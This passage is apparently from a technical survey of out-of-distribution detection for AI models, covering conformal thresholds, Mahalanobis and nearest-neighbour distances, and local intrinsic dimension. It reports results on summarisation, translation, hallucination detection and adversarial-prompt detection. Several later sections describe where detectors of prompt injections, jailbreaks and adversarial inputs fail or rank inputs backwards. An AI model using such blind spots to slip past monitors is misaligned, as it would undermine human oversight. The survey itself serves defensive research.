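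The threshold should be set on familiar inputs that were not used to fit the score. With 1,000 Gaussian training points in 500 dimensions, for example, the estimated covariance matrix fits the training points so closely that new points from the same source have, on average, about twice the squared Mahalanobis distance of the training points. A threshold set on the training points would therefore flag nearly all new inputs from that source.

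Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn any score into a p-value with a known error rate. The developer sets aside n familiar inputs for calibration. If higher scores mean less familiar inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs scoring at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as x, then p(x) is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Flagging every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less gives a false positive rate of at most 1%, on average, because if x comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. It therefore has a 1% chance of being in the top ten.

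This guarantee holds for any score, however bad, so it doesn't ensure any level of recall. If the score were a random number, the p-values would still be valid, and the detector would flag 1% of familiar inputs and 1% of OOD inputs. A developer needs examples of a new kind of input to measure recall on it.

The guarantee on the false positive rate holds only on average across possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, about one developer in twenty would draw a calibration set that gives a false positive rate above roughly 1.6%. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of developers, such as 95%, but these can miss more real outliers.

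Combining many p-values can cause larger errors, because they all depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's method, for example, combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any unfamiliar inputs. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has a true rate of about 20.5%. They prove that another standard procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, still controls the average share of flags that are false. That share can be high even when the false positive rate is low. If one input in 1,000 is OOD and the detector catches half of these while flagging 1% of the rest, about 95% of its flags are false.

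The guarantee also fails if ordinary traffic changes after calibration. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions to covariate shift. These weight each calibration input by the ratio of its new density to its old one, a ratio that is hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions.

### Early tests on summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues tested several of these scores on conditional language models, which turn one text into another. Their summarising model was PEGASUS, fine-tuned on BBC articles. They averaged its final-layer representations over all tokens, separately for the article and the generated summary, and fitted a Gaussian to the averages from 10,000 BBC examples. They fitted the background Gaussian to text from C4, a large collection of web pages. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing BBC articles from text from five other sources.

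| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publishers) | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of summary | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis, article | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, article | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, summary | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

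Distance flagged even news from other publishers as unfamiliar, whereas perplexity ranked CNN and Daily Mail articles as slightly more familiar than the BBC's. A simple classifier trained to tell BBC articles from web pages matched or outperformed relative Mahalanobis distance, but was worse at distinguishing slightly unfamiliar sources from very unfamiliar ones.

The results on English–French translation were less consistent. Relative Mahalanobis distance on the input reached 0.97 for film subtitles but only 0.39 for legal texts. The legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, which may explain why no method detected them.

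Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated parts of this work and got some very different figures. Mahalanobis distance on the summaries detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.94 originally, possibly because Ren, Luo and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to human-written summaries, which differ from generated ones. The change was even larger for perplexity, whose AUROC on technical IT texts was 0.34 in the 2022 experiment and 0.91 in the new one. Both experiments used the same type of translation model and the same training corpus, but the newer model was trained for far fewer steps. Perplexity may therefore depend heavily on details of training that have little to do with how new an input is.

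### Withholding answers that are likely to be bad

In selective generation, a system estimates the quality of each answer and withholds only those that are probably bad, so it can still answer some unfamiliar inputs. Ren, Luo and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with each score. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

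| Score | BBC articles only | All sources together |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Distance was almost useless for predicting which summaries of familiar articles were good, but it helped when unfamiliar sources were mixed in. Perplexity was weaker on unfamiliar sources, and its correlation with summary quality fell to 0.07 on chat dialogues. A score combining the two worked best overall. As the system withheld more summaries, it started with those of Reddit stories and chat dialogues, and it withheld hardly any of BBC or CNN and Daily Mail articles until it was withholding about 30% of the total.

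Filtering inputs by distance alone can make a system worse, as Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) found in *RAINPROOF*. They set a filter based on Mahalanobis distance to remove 20% of familiar inputs to translation models, and measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a human one from 0 to 100. When the unfamiliar inputs were in a language related to the expected one, such as Catalan for a Spanish model, the filter removed 60% of them and average BLEU rose from 50.1 to 55.3. When the unfamiliar inputs came from a new field, such as medicine, the filter removed 63%, but average BLEU fell from 46.2 to 45.4.

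Recall was nearly the same for inputs in the wrong languages and inputs from new fields, but the models translated inputs from new fields much better. Their average score was 18.3 on the wrong languages and 43.3 on the new fields, not far below the 46.9 on familiar text. Removing inputs from new fields therefore mostly removed acceptable translations.

### When one Gaussian does not fit

Darrin and colleagues also object that Mahalanobis distance assumes the data has a single centre, which they report is false for text generation. Researchers can give each of a classifier's classes its own mean, but a general text generator has no labelled classes. Suppose half the training texts lie around −10 and half around 10, each group with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both groups has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 10. A new text at 0 gets a distance of 0, the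 lowest possible, although it is 10 standard deviations from the mean of either group.

The assumption often fails within a single class too. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the representations of each class of images and found that none followed a Gaussian distribution. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the lengths of image networks' representations varied far more than a Gaussian would allow. In one network, images with short representations got low scores whether or not they were familiar. This helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors often miss plain black images, which tend to have short representations. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a detector using that network missed 58% of OOD images on one test, compared with 31% for a slightly less accurate network whose representations fit the Gaussian assumption better.

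Their remedy is to scale every representation to length 1 before computing the mean and covariance. This scaling improved detection consistently across 44 networks. It doesn't remove separate clusters, however, so a developer without class labels would still have to find them.

A mixture of several Gaussians is the obvious solution to the cluster problem, but Müller and Hein report that nobody had made one work as an add-on detector for networks trained on ImageNet. *GEM* (2025) uses a simpler mixture for agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. It measures each familiar input's distance from the overall mean, fits a mixture to these distances and accepts new inputs whose distance falls within one of the resulting bands. It sets the number of bands using a criterion that penalises extra components. The method was 98% to 100% accurate on smartphones and web browsers but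 only 83% to 88% on computers. It can't distinguish between inputs that are at the same distance from the mean but in different directions. If the two groups in the earlier example were at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), it would accept a new input at (0, 10).

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the problem by making no assumption about clusters. Sun and colleagues compared it with Mahalanobis distance on a classifier for small photographs, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Nearest-neighbour distance missed an average of 29% of the images across five OOD collections, and Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections, but its average was worse because it missed 68% and 84% of the images in the other two. On summarisation, Hofmann and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance had a lower average AUROC than Mahalanobis distance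 for the articles (0.80 against 0.88) and a slightly higher one for the summaries (0.88 against 0.86).

### Which layer and which tokens to read

A language model computes a representation for every token at every layer, so a developer has to choose which ones to use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which monitors a guard model, averages the token representations at the second-to-last layer. It computes one mean for safe training inputs and another for unsafe ones, then measures a new input's distance to the nearer mean. *Conversational Context Classification* (2026) compares the layers of large language models, using a detector that draws a boundary around the representations of normal conversations.

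Averaging over tokens can hide what is unusual about a text. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are near (0, 0), so no score computed from them can separate the two groups, even though tokens from one group never overlap with tokens from the other.

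The AP-OOD method replaces the plain average with several weighted averages and learns the weights from familiar texts. With a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, AP-OOD missed 13% of CNN and Daily Mail articles, while Mahalanobis distance on plain averages missed 92%. On translation inputs, AP-OOD raised the average AUROC only from 0.71 to 0.75, so plain averaging was not the main difficulty there.

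A developer can also score every token separately and report the highest score. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this for models that control robots, using the last layer and separate statistics for each token position. Taking the maximum stops ordinary tokens from diluting an unusual one. But long texts are more likely to score high by chance, so a developer may need a different threshold for each length.

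Researchers also disagree about whether to measure distance with the model's features from before or after fine-tuning. *Trust The Typical* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained models group texts into clean clusters by domain, and that fine-tuning breaks these up and leaves gaps where unfamiliar texts can go undetected. But Ren, Fort and colleagues found that fine-tuning a large image model raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.67 to 0.94. Fine-tuning probably helps when inputs are novel in the features that the task needs, and hurts when they are novel in other ways. For an assistant, nobody knows in advance which features will matter.

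### Rankings that come out backwards

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect in larger language models because their training data cover so much. Darrin and colleagues tested BLOOMZ, a multilingual model trained to follow instructions, with German as the unfamiliar language. Mahalanobis distance detected the German inputs with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.92 for changes of language in smaller, specialised translation models.

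In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested five language models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. The study described each input with nine numbers that summarise how its representation changes from layer to layer, then measured the input's Mahalanobis distance from a set of 200 to 250 normal examples. On held-out toxic conversations and hateful tweets, the distance score had AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.44 for the main model, so harmful texts tended to be closer to the normal examples than harmless texts were. A linear classifier using the same nine numbers reached 0.66 and 0.64, so the numbers contained useful information even though the distance score tended to rank harmful and harmless texts the wrong way round.

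The average squared distance of a group has two parts:

average of MD(z) = MD(centre of the group) + spread of the group around its centre.

Suppose normal texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while hateful texts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average squared distance from the normal mean is 0 + 1 = 1 for the normal texts and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the hateful ones. The hateful texts are centred farther from the normal mean, but they vary so little that individually they tend to lie closer to it. Saghir found this pattern in the real data. For toxic conversations, the more distant centre added 0.7 to the average squared distance and the tighter spread subtracted 2.4.

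Reversing the ranking would not work in general, because unusual texts scored higher on other tests, with an AUROC of 0.74 for spam. Of ten further comparisons, five had an AUROC clearly above 0.5 and five were inconclusive. Toxic text is also common in pretraining data, so these reversals are better evidence of whether harmful text looks unusual than of whether distance detects new text. *Trust The Typical* argues that adversarial prompts are OOD by definition, because they must deviate from natural language. Saghir's detector separated prompt injections from normal inputs with an AUROC of 0.71, but it did no better than chance on one collection of jailbreaks.

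Text length can also make a detector look much better than it is. Another score in the study, adapted from a method for detecting false statements, had an AUROC of 0.92 on spam. When Saghir compared only spam and normal messages of similar length, its AUROC fell to 0.53. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance barely changed, so length did not explain all the successes.

### When the training data are enormous or secret

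Mahalanobis distance is easier to compute over trillions of tokens than nearest-neighbour distance, because it needs only the mean and covariance of the representations, which *ReMaD* collects in a single pass through the training data. For representations with 4,096 coordinates, these are about 17 million numbers in total, however large the dataset is. Nearest-neighbour distance needs the representations themselves. Those of K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens would fill about 124 petabytes at two bytes per coordinate. Storing one average for every 1,000 tokens would reduce this to 15 billion vectors, or 124 terabytes. Sun and colleagues note that approximate search can handle billions of items in milliseconds, but the developer would still have to run the model over the whole corpus once.

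Searching a random sample of the training data takes much less compute than searching all of it, but it will make rare training material look new. A topic that appears in one document in a million has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100,000 documents.

Alignment datasets are far smaller. Storing one vector of this size for each of the roughly 90,000 safety examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set would take less than a gigabyte, so a developer could easily measure a new prompt's distance from all of them. This comparison is also more relevant to whether alignment training covered the prompt. The obstacles that Hofmann and colleagues list for large language models include the mixture of training stages, secret training data, and the difficulty of finding test inputs that such broad training has missed.

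Outsiders usually have no access to either dataset. They can instead measure an input's distance from a substitute, such as conversations they consider normal or a public collection like C4. An input may be far from the substitute even if the model saw plenty of similar text in training.

Some methods need no reference data. Darrin and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty by comparing its probabilities for each next token with a uniform distribution, then averaging the result over the generated text. In specialised translation models, this score detected changes of language better than Mahalanobis distance did, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.92. On BLOOMZ it did worse, with 0.58 against 0.66.

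Other methods use the network's internals. *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* (2021) looks for scores that need only the network's activations and parameters. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*, proposes altering an input slightly and measuring how much the activations in a middle layer change. The post argues that training makes a network sensitive to differences among familiar inputs and lets it discard differences among unfamiliar ones, so a small change in activations suggests an unfamiliar input. The evidence is a handful of images, some with scribbles drawn on them.

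A reader objected that a network may well respond strongly in some familiar regions and weakly in others. This is a serious problem for classifiers, whose outputs often change fastest near the boundary between two classes, where there may be little training data, and slowest in the middle of a class, where there is plenty. Another reader suggested training an autoencoder and measuring its reconstruction error, but that again requires training data. Even with a good weights-only score, choosing a threshold with a known false positive rate would require some familiar inputs.

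## Intrinsic dimension and whether it can flag unfamiliar inputs

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe the data locally. The number of training examples needed for every input to have one nearby depends on this dimension. Researchers have also estimated the dimension around single inputs, called the local intrinsic dimension (LID), and used it as a warning sign that an input is unfamiliar.

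### How many examples cover a region

Placing training examples 0.1 apart takes about 10 examples for an interval of length 1, about 100 for a square of side 1, and about 10^d for a d-dimensional cube of side 1. A set's covering number is the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it. Under the locality assumption, covering a region gives a guarantee for every input in it, because each input has a known example nearby.

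The exponent is the data's intrinsic dimension, regardless of how many coordinates store the data. A curve in a 4,096-dimensional space still needs only about ten examples per unit of length. So if prompts had a low intrinsic dimension, a modest alignment dataset could contain an example close to every prompt, even if nearly every new prompt lay outside the dataset's convex hull.

N examples spread evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube are spaced about N^(−1/d) apart. The table gives this spacing for the roughly 90,000 safety examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set and for K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, counting each token as one example.

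| Intrinsic dimension | Spacing with 90,000 examples | Spacing with 15.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

These figures understate how hard it is to cover a high-dimensional space. The corners of a cube with side s are s√d/2 from its centre, so when examples are spaced 0.1 apart in 100 dimensions, some inputs are still 0.5 from the nearest example.

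*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a dimension of around 10 for the tokens of a single prompt and around 40 for the last tokens of many prompts. The second figure is more relevant to comparing a new prompt with training prompts, and 90,000 examples spread evenly through 40 dimensions would cover very little of the space. Real prompts cluster, so common requests have much closer neighbours than even spacing would give, and rare ones have more distant neighbours.

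### Estimating the dimension from neighbours

Let F(r) be the share of the data within a distance r of a point. Doubling r doubles F on a line, quadruples it on a flat surface and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions, so F(r) is about c × r^d for small r. Michael Houle's definition of LID extracts the exponent:

LID = limit of r × F′(r) / F(r) as r goes to 0.

Substituting c × r^d gives d. With real data r can't go to zero, because a small enough ball contains no other points. Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel proposed the most common estimator in 2004. It uses the distances r₁, …, r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

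1. Assume the data are evenly dense within the distance r_k. A neighbour in this ball then lies within a distance r of the centre with probability (r/r_k)^d.
2. The quantity ln(r_k/r) exceeds u when r is less than r_k × e^(−u), which has probability e^(−du). A quantity with this distribution averages 1/d.
3. Average the logarithms over the k − 1 nearer neighbours and invert the result:

LID ≈ [ (1/(k − 1)) × Σ ln(r_k/r_j) ]^(−1), with j running from 1 to k − 1.

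*Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) derives the same formula by maximum likelihood. It models the number of neighbours within a growing radius as a random process whose rate depends on d, and chooses the d that makes the observed distances most probable.

The TwoNN estimator uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ of each point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the chance that μ exceeds m is m^(−d), so half the points have a ratio above 1.41 in two dimensions and above 1.07 in ten. If we plot −ln(share of points with a ratio above m) against ln m, the slope is d. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, chose this estimator because it is simple and handles uneven density. The density has to be constant only out to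 each point's second neighbour. But a single ratio is very noisy, so TwoNN normally gives one estimate for a whole dataset.

Persistent homology links all pairs of points within a given distance and tracks how clusters merge as that distance grows. The simplest dimension estimate based on it uses the length of the shortest tree that connects all the points. With n points spread over a d-dimensional region, neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart, so the tree's n − 1 links have a total length of about n^(1 − 1/d). Measuring the tree for samples of several sizes gives the exponent, and hence d. An exponent of 0.90 means ten dimensions and 0.92 means 12.5, so a small error in the exponent causes a much larger error in the dimension. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) compared estimators on texts and found that persistent homology agreed best with the others,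 with correlations above 0.67, while TwoNN deviated most.

### What the estimate does far from the data

The table applies the Levina–Bickel formula to five inputs, using five neighbours each.

| Distances to the five nearest examples | Fifth distance | LID |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4 | 10.4 | 41 |
| 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 | 16 | 4.2 |
| 0.50, 0.505, 0.51, 0.515, 0.52 | 0.52 | 41 |
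| 0.1, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 | 10.3 | 0.9 |

The input with distances from 10.0 to 10.4 is far from all the data, and its LID of 41 is ten times that of the input among its neighbours, but 41 isn't the dimension of any surface. The formula gives a high value whenever all the neighbours are about equally far away. This happens in high-dimensional data, but also around a point far from a low-dimensional surface.

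Moving the input in the top row straight off the surface to a height h increases its distance to each neighbour from s to √(s² + h²). The estimate rises from 4.2 on the surface to 6.5 at h = 1, 60 at h = 5 and 227 at h = 10.

LID depends only on the ratios between neighbour distances, so it ignores overall scale. An input whose neighbours are at distances 10, 12, 14, 15 and 16 gets the same LID as one ten times closer to its neighbours. This could be useful for rare but familiar topics, where training examples are sparse and nearest-neighbour distance would raise a false alarm. It could also be dangerous, because LID would miss a new kind of input that happened to have ordinary ratios. LID can also flag an input only 0.5 from its nearest example, if the examples on the nearby surface are so densely packed that the input is far from the surface compared with the gaps between them.

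In the bottom row, one odd training example at a distance of 0.1 is enough to reduce the LID to 0.9, even though every other example is at least 10 away. An exact duplicate reduces the estimate to zero, so duplicates have to be removed from the reference data first.

### True and false answers

Yin and colleagues tested whether LID could identify a language model's wrong answers. They had two Llama-2 models answer 2,000 questions from each of four collections. They then took the activations from a middle layer at the last token of each answer and estimated the LID from 500 neighbours. In a check on 1,000 answers per collection, wrong answers had a higher average LID than correct ones, at 12.0 against 8.7 for TriviaQA and 16.1 against 14.0 for CoQA.

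LID, which needs only one answer per question, distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.746 for the smaller model and 0.764 for the larger. The best competing method, which samples ten answers per question and measures how much they differ in meaning, reached 0.694 and 0.736.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer mixes the human-written text of the question with text that follows the model's own patterns, and that describing this mixture takes more variables. In a few examples, they gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it write the rest. These mixed answers usually had a higher LID than either the answer written entirely by a human or the one written entirely by the model.

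The score doesn't seem to measure unfamiliarity relative to the reference answers. When the neighbours came from another collection, the AUROC on TriviaQA was between 0.724 and 0.765, close to the original 0.748. The method also worked best when the neighbours included nearly the whole reference set, so the most useful estimate was hardly local.

The result has not held on newer models. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same score over five question collections, and its average AUROC was 0.530 on Llama-3.1 and 0.558 on Mistral. On the three collections that both teams used, the score's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77 with the smaller Llama-2 model but 0.50 to 0.55 with the newer models.

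Some of the difference may come from the choice of token. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 often kept writing after answering, sometimes repeating or contradicting itself, so its last token could reflect this extra text. Cutting each answer after its first sentence improved every method they tried. The teams also used different rules for deciding which answers were correct.

A small classifier trained on one layer's activations still reached an average AUROC of 0.725 for Llama-3.1 and 0.853 for Mistral. Wang and colleagues chose the layer by finding the first lasting peak in the intrinsic dimension of the whole dataset. Intrinsic dimension was therefore more useful for choosing a layer than for judging single answers.

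### Images that a generative model rates too highly

Some image generators can calculate the probability density of any image, and they often give a higher density to images unlike their training data than to images like it. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, trained one on small pictures of clothing. The model never generates handwritten digits, but it gave them a higher density than clothing. Using low density to detect digits therefore had an AUROC of 0.073, far worse than guessing.

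Kamkari and colleagues explain this by distinguishing density from probability. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a thin region can have a high density and almost no probability. Suppose a model puts nearly all its probability in a flat disc of width 1 and thickness ε, and a small share δ in a needle of length 1 and thickness ε. The density is about 1/ε in the disc and δ/ε² in the needle. If δ is one in a million and ε is one in ten million, the needle is ten times as dense as the disc, but only one sample in a million comes from it.

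The needle has one dimension and the disc has two, so we can use dimension to tell which high densities to distrust. Kamkari and colleagues flag an image if its density is low, or if its density is high but its local intrinsic dimension (LID) is low. They estimate the LID from the model, because nearest-neighbour estimates need data near the input and a new kind of input has none. One of their models turns random noise into images by a reversible function. For this model, the LID is the number of independent directions in which a small change in the noise changes the image by more than a threshold, which they set using only training images.

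| Training images | New images | AUROC, density alone | AUROC, density and LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Celebrity faces | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.987 | 0.987 |

The second check improves detection a lot where the density was most misleading, and doesn't worsen it where density already worked. The figures for the combined method are somewhat optimistic, because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false positive rate, which a developer couldn't identify without examples of the new images.

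In these experiments a low LID is the warning sign, whereas the nearest-neighbour estimate rises far from the data. Kamkari and colleagues measure the dimension of the region where the model has concentrated its density, and a simple image lies in a low-dimensional region. The nearest-neighbour estimate rises because an input far from the data is nearly the same distance from each of its neighbours. A developer who used one method with the other's threshold direction would flag the wrong inputs.

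Kamkari and colleagues' method applies only to two kinds of image generator. Developers can't use it directly on language models, which assign probabilities to discrete tokens.

### How fine-tuning changes the dimension

*Less is More* (2025) reports evidence that dimension can reveal which data a model was fine-tuned on. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on 10,000 examples from a collection of dialogues about bookings and travel. They then used the model, both before and after fine-tuning, to embed separate dialogues from the same collection. For each of 60,000 tokens, they applied TwoNN to the 128 nearest tokens.

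Fine-tuning lowered the average local dimension on the dialogues by 1.19 standard deviations. The difference was only 0.08 on Reddit comments and 0.10 on Wikipedia articles. The drop was similar for training, validation and test dialogues, so it depended on the source of the text and not on whether the model had seen that dialogue. The paper proposes using such shifts to infer, without labels, whether test data overlap with the fine-tuning data.

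A developer would want to know something similar about alignment training. If the dimension fell only on the kinds of conversation that the alignment data covered, an unchanged dimension would be a warning that a conversation was of some other kind. But the experiment compares whole collections, each represented by thousands of texts. The researchers leave for future work the question of how well the dimension can identify a model's training data.

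A falling dimension isn't a general sign of fine-tuning either. Janapati and Ji fine-tuned two larger Llama models on 1,000 examples from each of eight datasets and applied TwoNN to the last tokens of thousands of prompts. The dimension sometimes fell at first but then generally rose, on both training and validation prompts. Yin and colleagues also saw it rise when they trained Llama-2 to follow instructions. Janapati and Ji's results may differ from those in *Less is More* because they compared whole prompts rather than neighbourhoods of tokens.

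The link with performance is just as uncertain. In *Less is More*, a two-layer model learned modular addition, and the dimension of its training representations dropped just as it began to answer new sums correctly. With too few training sums, the dimension stayed flat and the model never generalised. Yin and colleagues instead found lower dimensions at the training steps where accuracy dipped. Janapati and Ji looked for the same pattern and generally did not find it.

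### Texts and reasoning traces

Genre strongly affects the intrinsic dimension of a text. Pedashenko and colleagues treated the tokens of each text as a cloud of points and estimated its dimension for 172,750 texts. Scientific writing had a dimension of about 8, encyclopedic text about 9, and fiction and opinion about 10.5. The order was nearly the same for three language models. A detector that flagged high values would therefore flag stories and personal essays first, although pretraining data contain plenty of both.

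Researchers disagree on whether intrinsic dimension provides information beyond perplexity. Viswanathan and colleagues found that texts with a higher dimension tended to have higher perplexity, in a sample of 2,244 texts cut to 1,024 tokens each. Pedashenko and colleagues report that the relationship essentially disappears once they control for length. Length can't explain the correlation Viswanathan and colleagues found, because their texts were all the same length, so the two results may differ because of the estimators or the models.

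The choice of points can even reverse a result. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens of a prompt, destroying its meaning, the dimension of its token cloud rose. In earlier work they cite, shuffling lowered the dimension of a cloud made from the last tokens of many prompts. They explain that the first cloud reflects how the parts of one text relate to each other, while the second reflects the mix of texts in the collection. A developer trying to detect meaningless input would need to know which cloud was measured before deciding whether high or low values were suspicious.

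Intrinsic dimension also varies by layer. Viswanathan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both found that it peaks in early or middle layers, but Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a dip in the middle layers. They collected the last activation at each step while a model reasoned through school mathematics problems. They interpret the dip as the stage where the model turns particular words into abstract rules. In support, they report that classifiers could recognise a rule in the middle layers even when its words were new. Their dimension estimate averages over all the reasoning steps, so it describes a layer rather than a single step or problem.

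*Intrinsic dimension* can also mean the number of parameters one has to adjust for a model to learn a task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses the term in this sense. When the researchers replaced half of the training examples with reasoning that led to wrong answers, the dimension rose about 500-fold for one style of reasoning and 125-fold for another, and accuracy fell by 12 to 13 percentage points. Contradictory examples are hard to compress into a simple rule. These results are evidence about the quality of a training set and don't provide a score for a new input.

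### Adversarial prompts

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, come closest to using LID as an alarm for a language model. Their harmless prompts came from four public collections, and their adversarial prompts, written to make models misbehave or answer wrongly, came from four others. They trained a small network to tell the four harmless collections apart and estimated the LID of each prompt in that network's representation. The average was 3.5 for harmless prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones. (The published formula multiplies the usual estimate by the number of neighbours, so these values are better read as scores than as numbers of variables.)

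The same idea failed to separate harmless from adversarial prompts when applied to individual tokens. The average LID of a prompt's tokens was about 10 in most collections of either kind, with standard deviations above 100 in one harmless collection and above 200 in one adversarial collection. The nearest neighbours of most words were punctuation and common words such as articles, which reveal little about meaning. Estimating one dimension for all of a prompt's tokens together also failed, because the estimate mostly reflected the prompt's length, with which it had a correlation of 0.92.

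The full detector combines the prompt's LID with a measure of how sharply the representation turns from one word to the next. It was 99% accurate, but its training examples included adversarial prompts. Versions trained only on harmless prompts were about 90% accurate, which is a better indication of how the method might handle unforeseen attacks.

Even that result doesn't establish whether a high LID indicates that a prompt is adversarial or just unfamiliar, because all the harmless prompts came from the collections that the network had learned to recognise and all the adversarial ones came from elsewhere. A harmless prompt from a fifth collection might also have a high LID, just as Feng and colleagues' distance detector flagged harmless Swahili conversations.

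Viswanathan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the intrinsic dimension of a prompt's token representations at every layer. It separated malicious from harmless prompts with 90% to 94% accuracy on three datasets, while the accuracy of the guard model Llama Guard 3 was 53% to 80%. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled prompts from the same datasets. In one dataset, the harmless examples were passages from a general text corpus, so the classifier could have succeeded by distinguishing instructions from ordinary documents. These results were for prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. On prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, the classifier's accuracy fell to 60% on one dataset and to 79% and 89% on the others.

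LID has a discouraging record at flagging unfamiliar inputs. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that it usually missed about half or more of the images altered to fool classifiers once the attacks varied, although it had first looked like a strong detector of such images.

### Noise and the choice of neighbours

An estimate for a single input is noisy even when every assumption holds. With five neighbours and a true dimension of 10, the middle 90% of Levina–Bickel estimates run from about 5 to 29. The range narrows to 7 to 15 with 20 neighbours and 9.3 to 10.8 with 500. But in a dataset of a few thousand examples, the nearest 500 may extend well beyond the area where the density is even. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the estimates fell from about 30 to about 6 as the number of neighbours grew.

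The estimates are also biased. Yin and colleagues checked several estimators on 1,000 artificial points with 4,096 coordinates. When the true dimension was 20, the Levina–Bickel estimate was 15.5 and TwoNN gave 17.5. A corrected version gave 20.3, but this rose to 22.4 when they added noise. A constant bias matters little for a detector, which only compares scores, but it does affect calculations of how many examples would cover a region. *Less is More* warns that its values depend on the sample and neighbourhood sizes and are not comparable between model architectures.

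Short texts have too few tokens for a reliable estimate of intrinsic dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues began with 261,758 texts and dropped about a third because they had fewer than 150 tokens, an unstable estimate, or an estimate outside the range 2 to 18. This is reasonable in a study of ordinary text, but a deployed detector has to score every input, and those with extreme estimates may be the ones it should flag.

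A simple model shows how noise limits LID as an alarm. Suppose familiar prompts lie evenly on a 40-dimensional surface and the detector uses 20 neighbours. The threshold must be about 1.8 times the true dimension if the detector is to flag only 1% of familiar prompts. If a new prompt lies at a height h above the surface and its neighbours are at a distance s along it, the prompt's LID estimate is multiplied by about 1 + h²/s². The detector therefore catches half of such prompts when h is about 0.9 times s.

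The distance from such a prompt to its neighbours is about 35% larger than for a familiar prompt. In 40 dimensions, even a thousandfold difference in density changes the typical neighbour distance by only 19%, because the distance depends on the fortieth root of the density. Plain nearest-neighbour distance would therefore detect the prompt more reliably than LID, unless density varied by a factor of more than about 140,000. Density may well vary that much in real representations, in which case LID could have an advantage.

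### When there may be no manifold to measure

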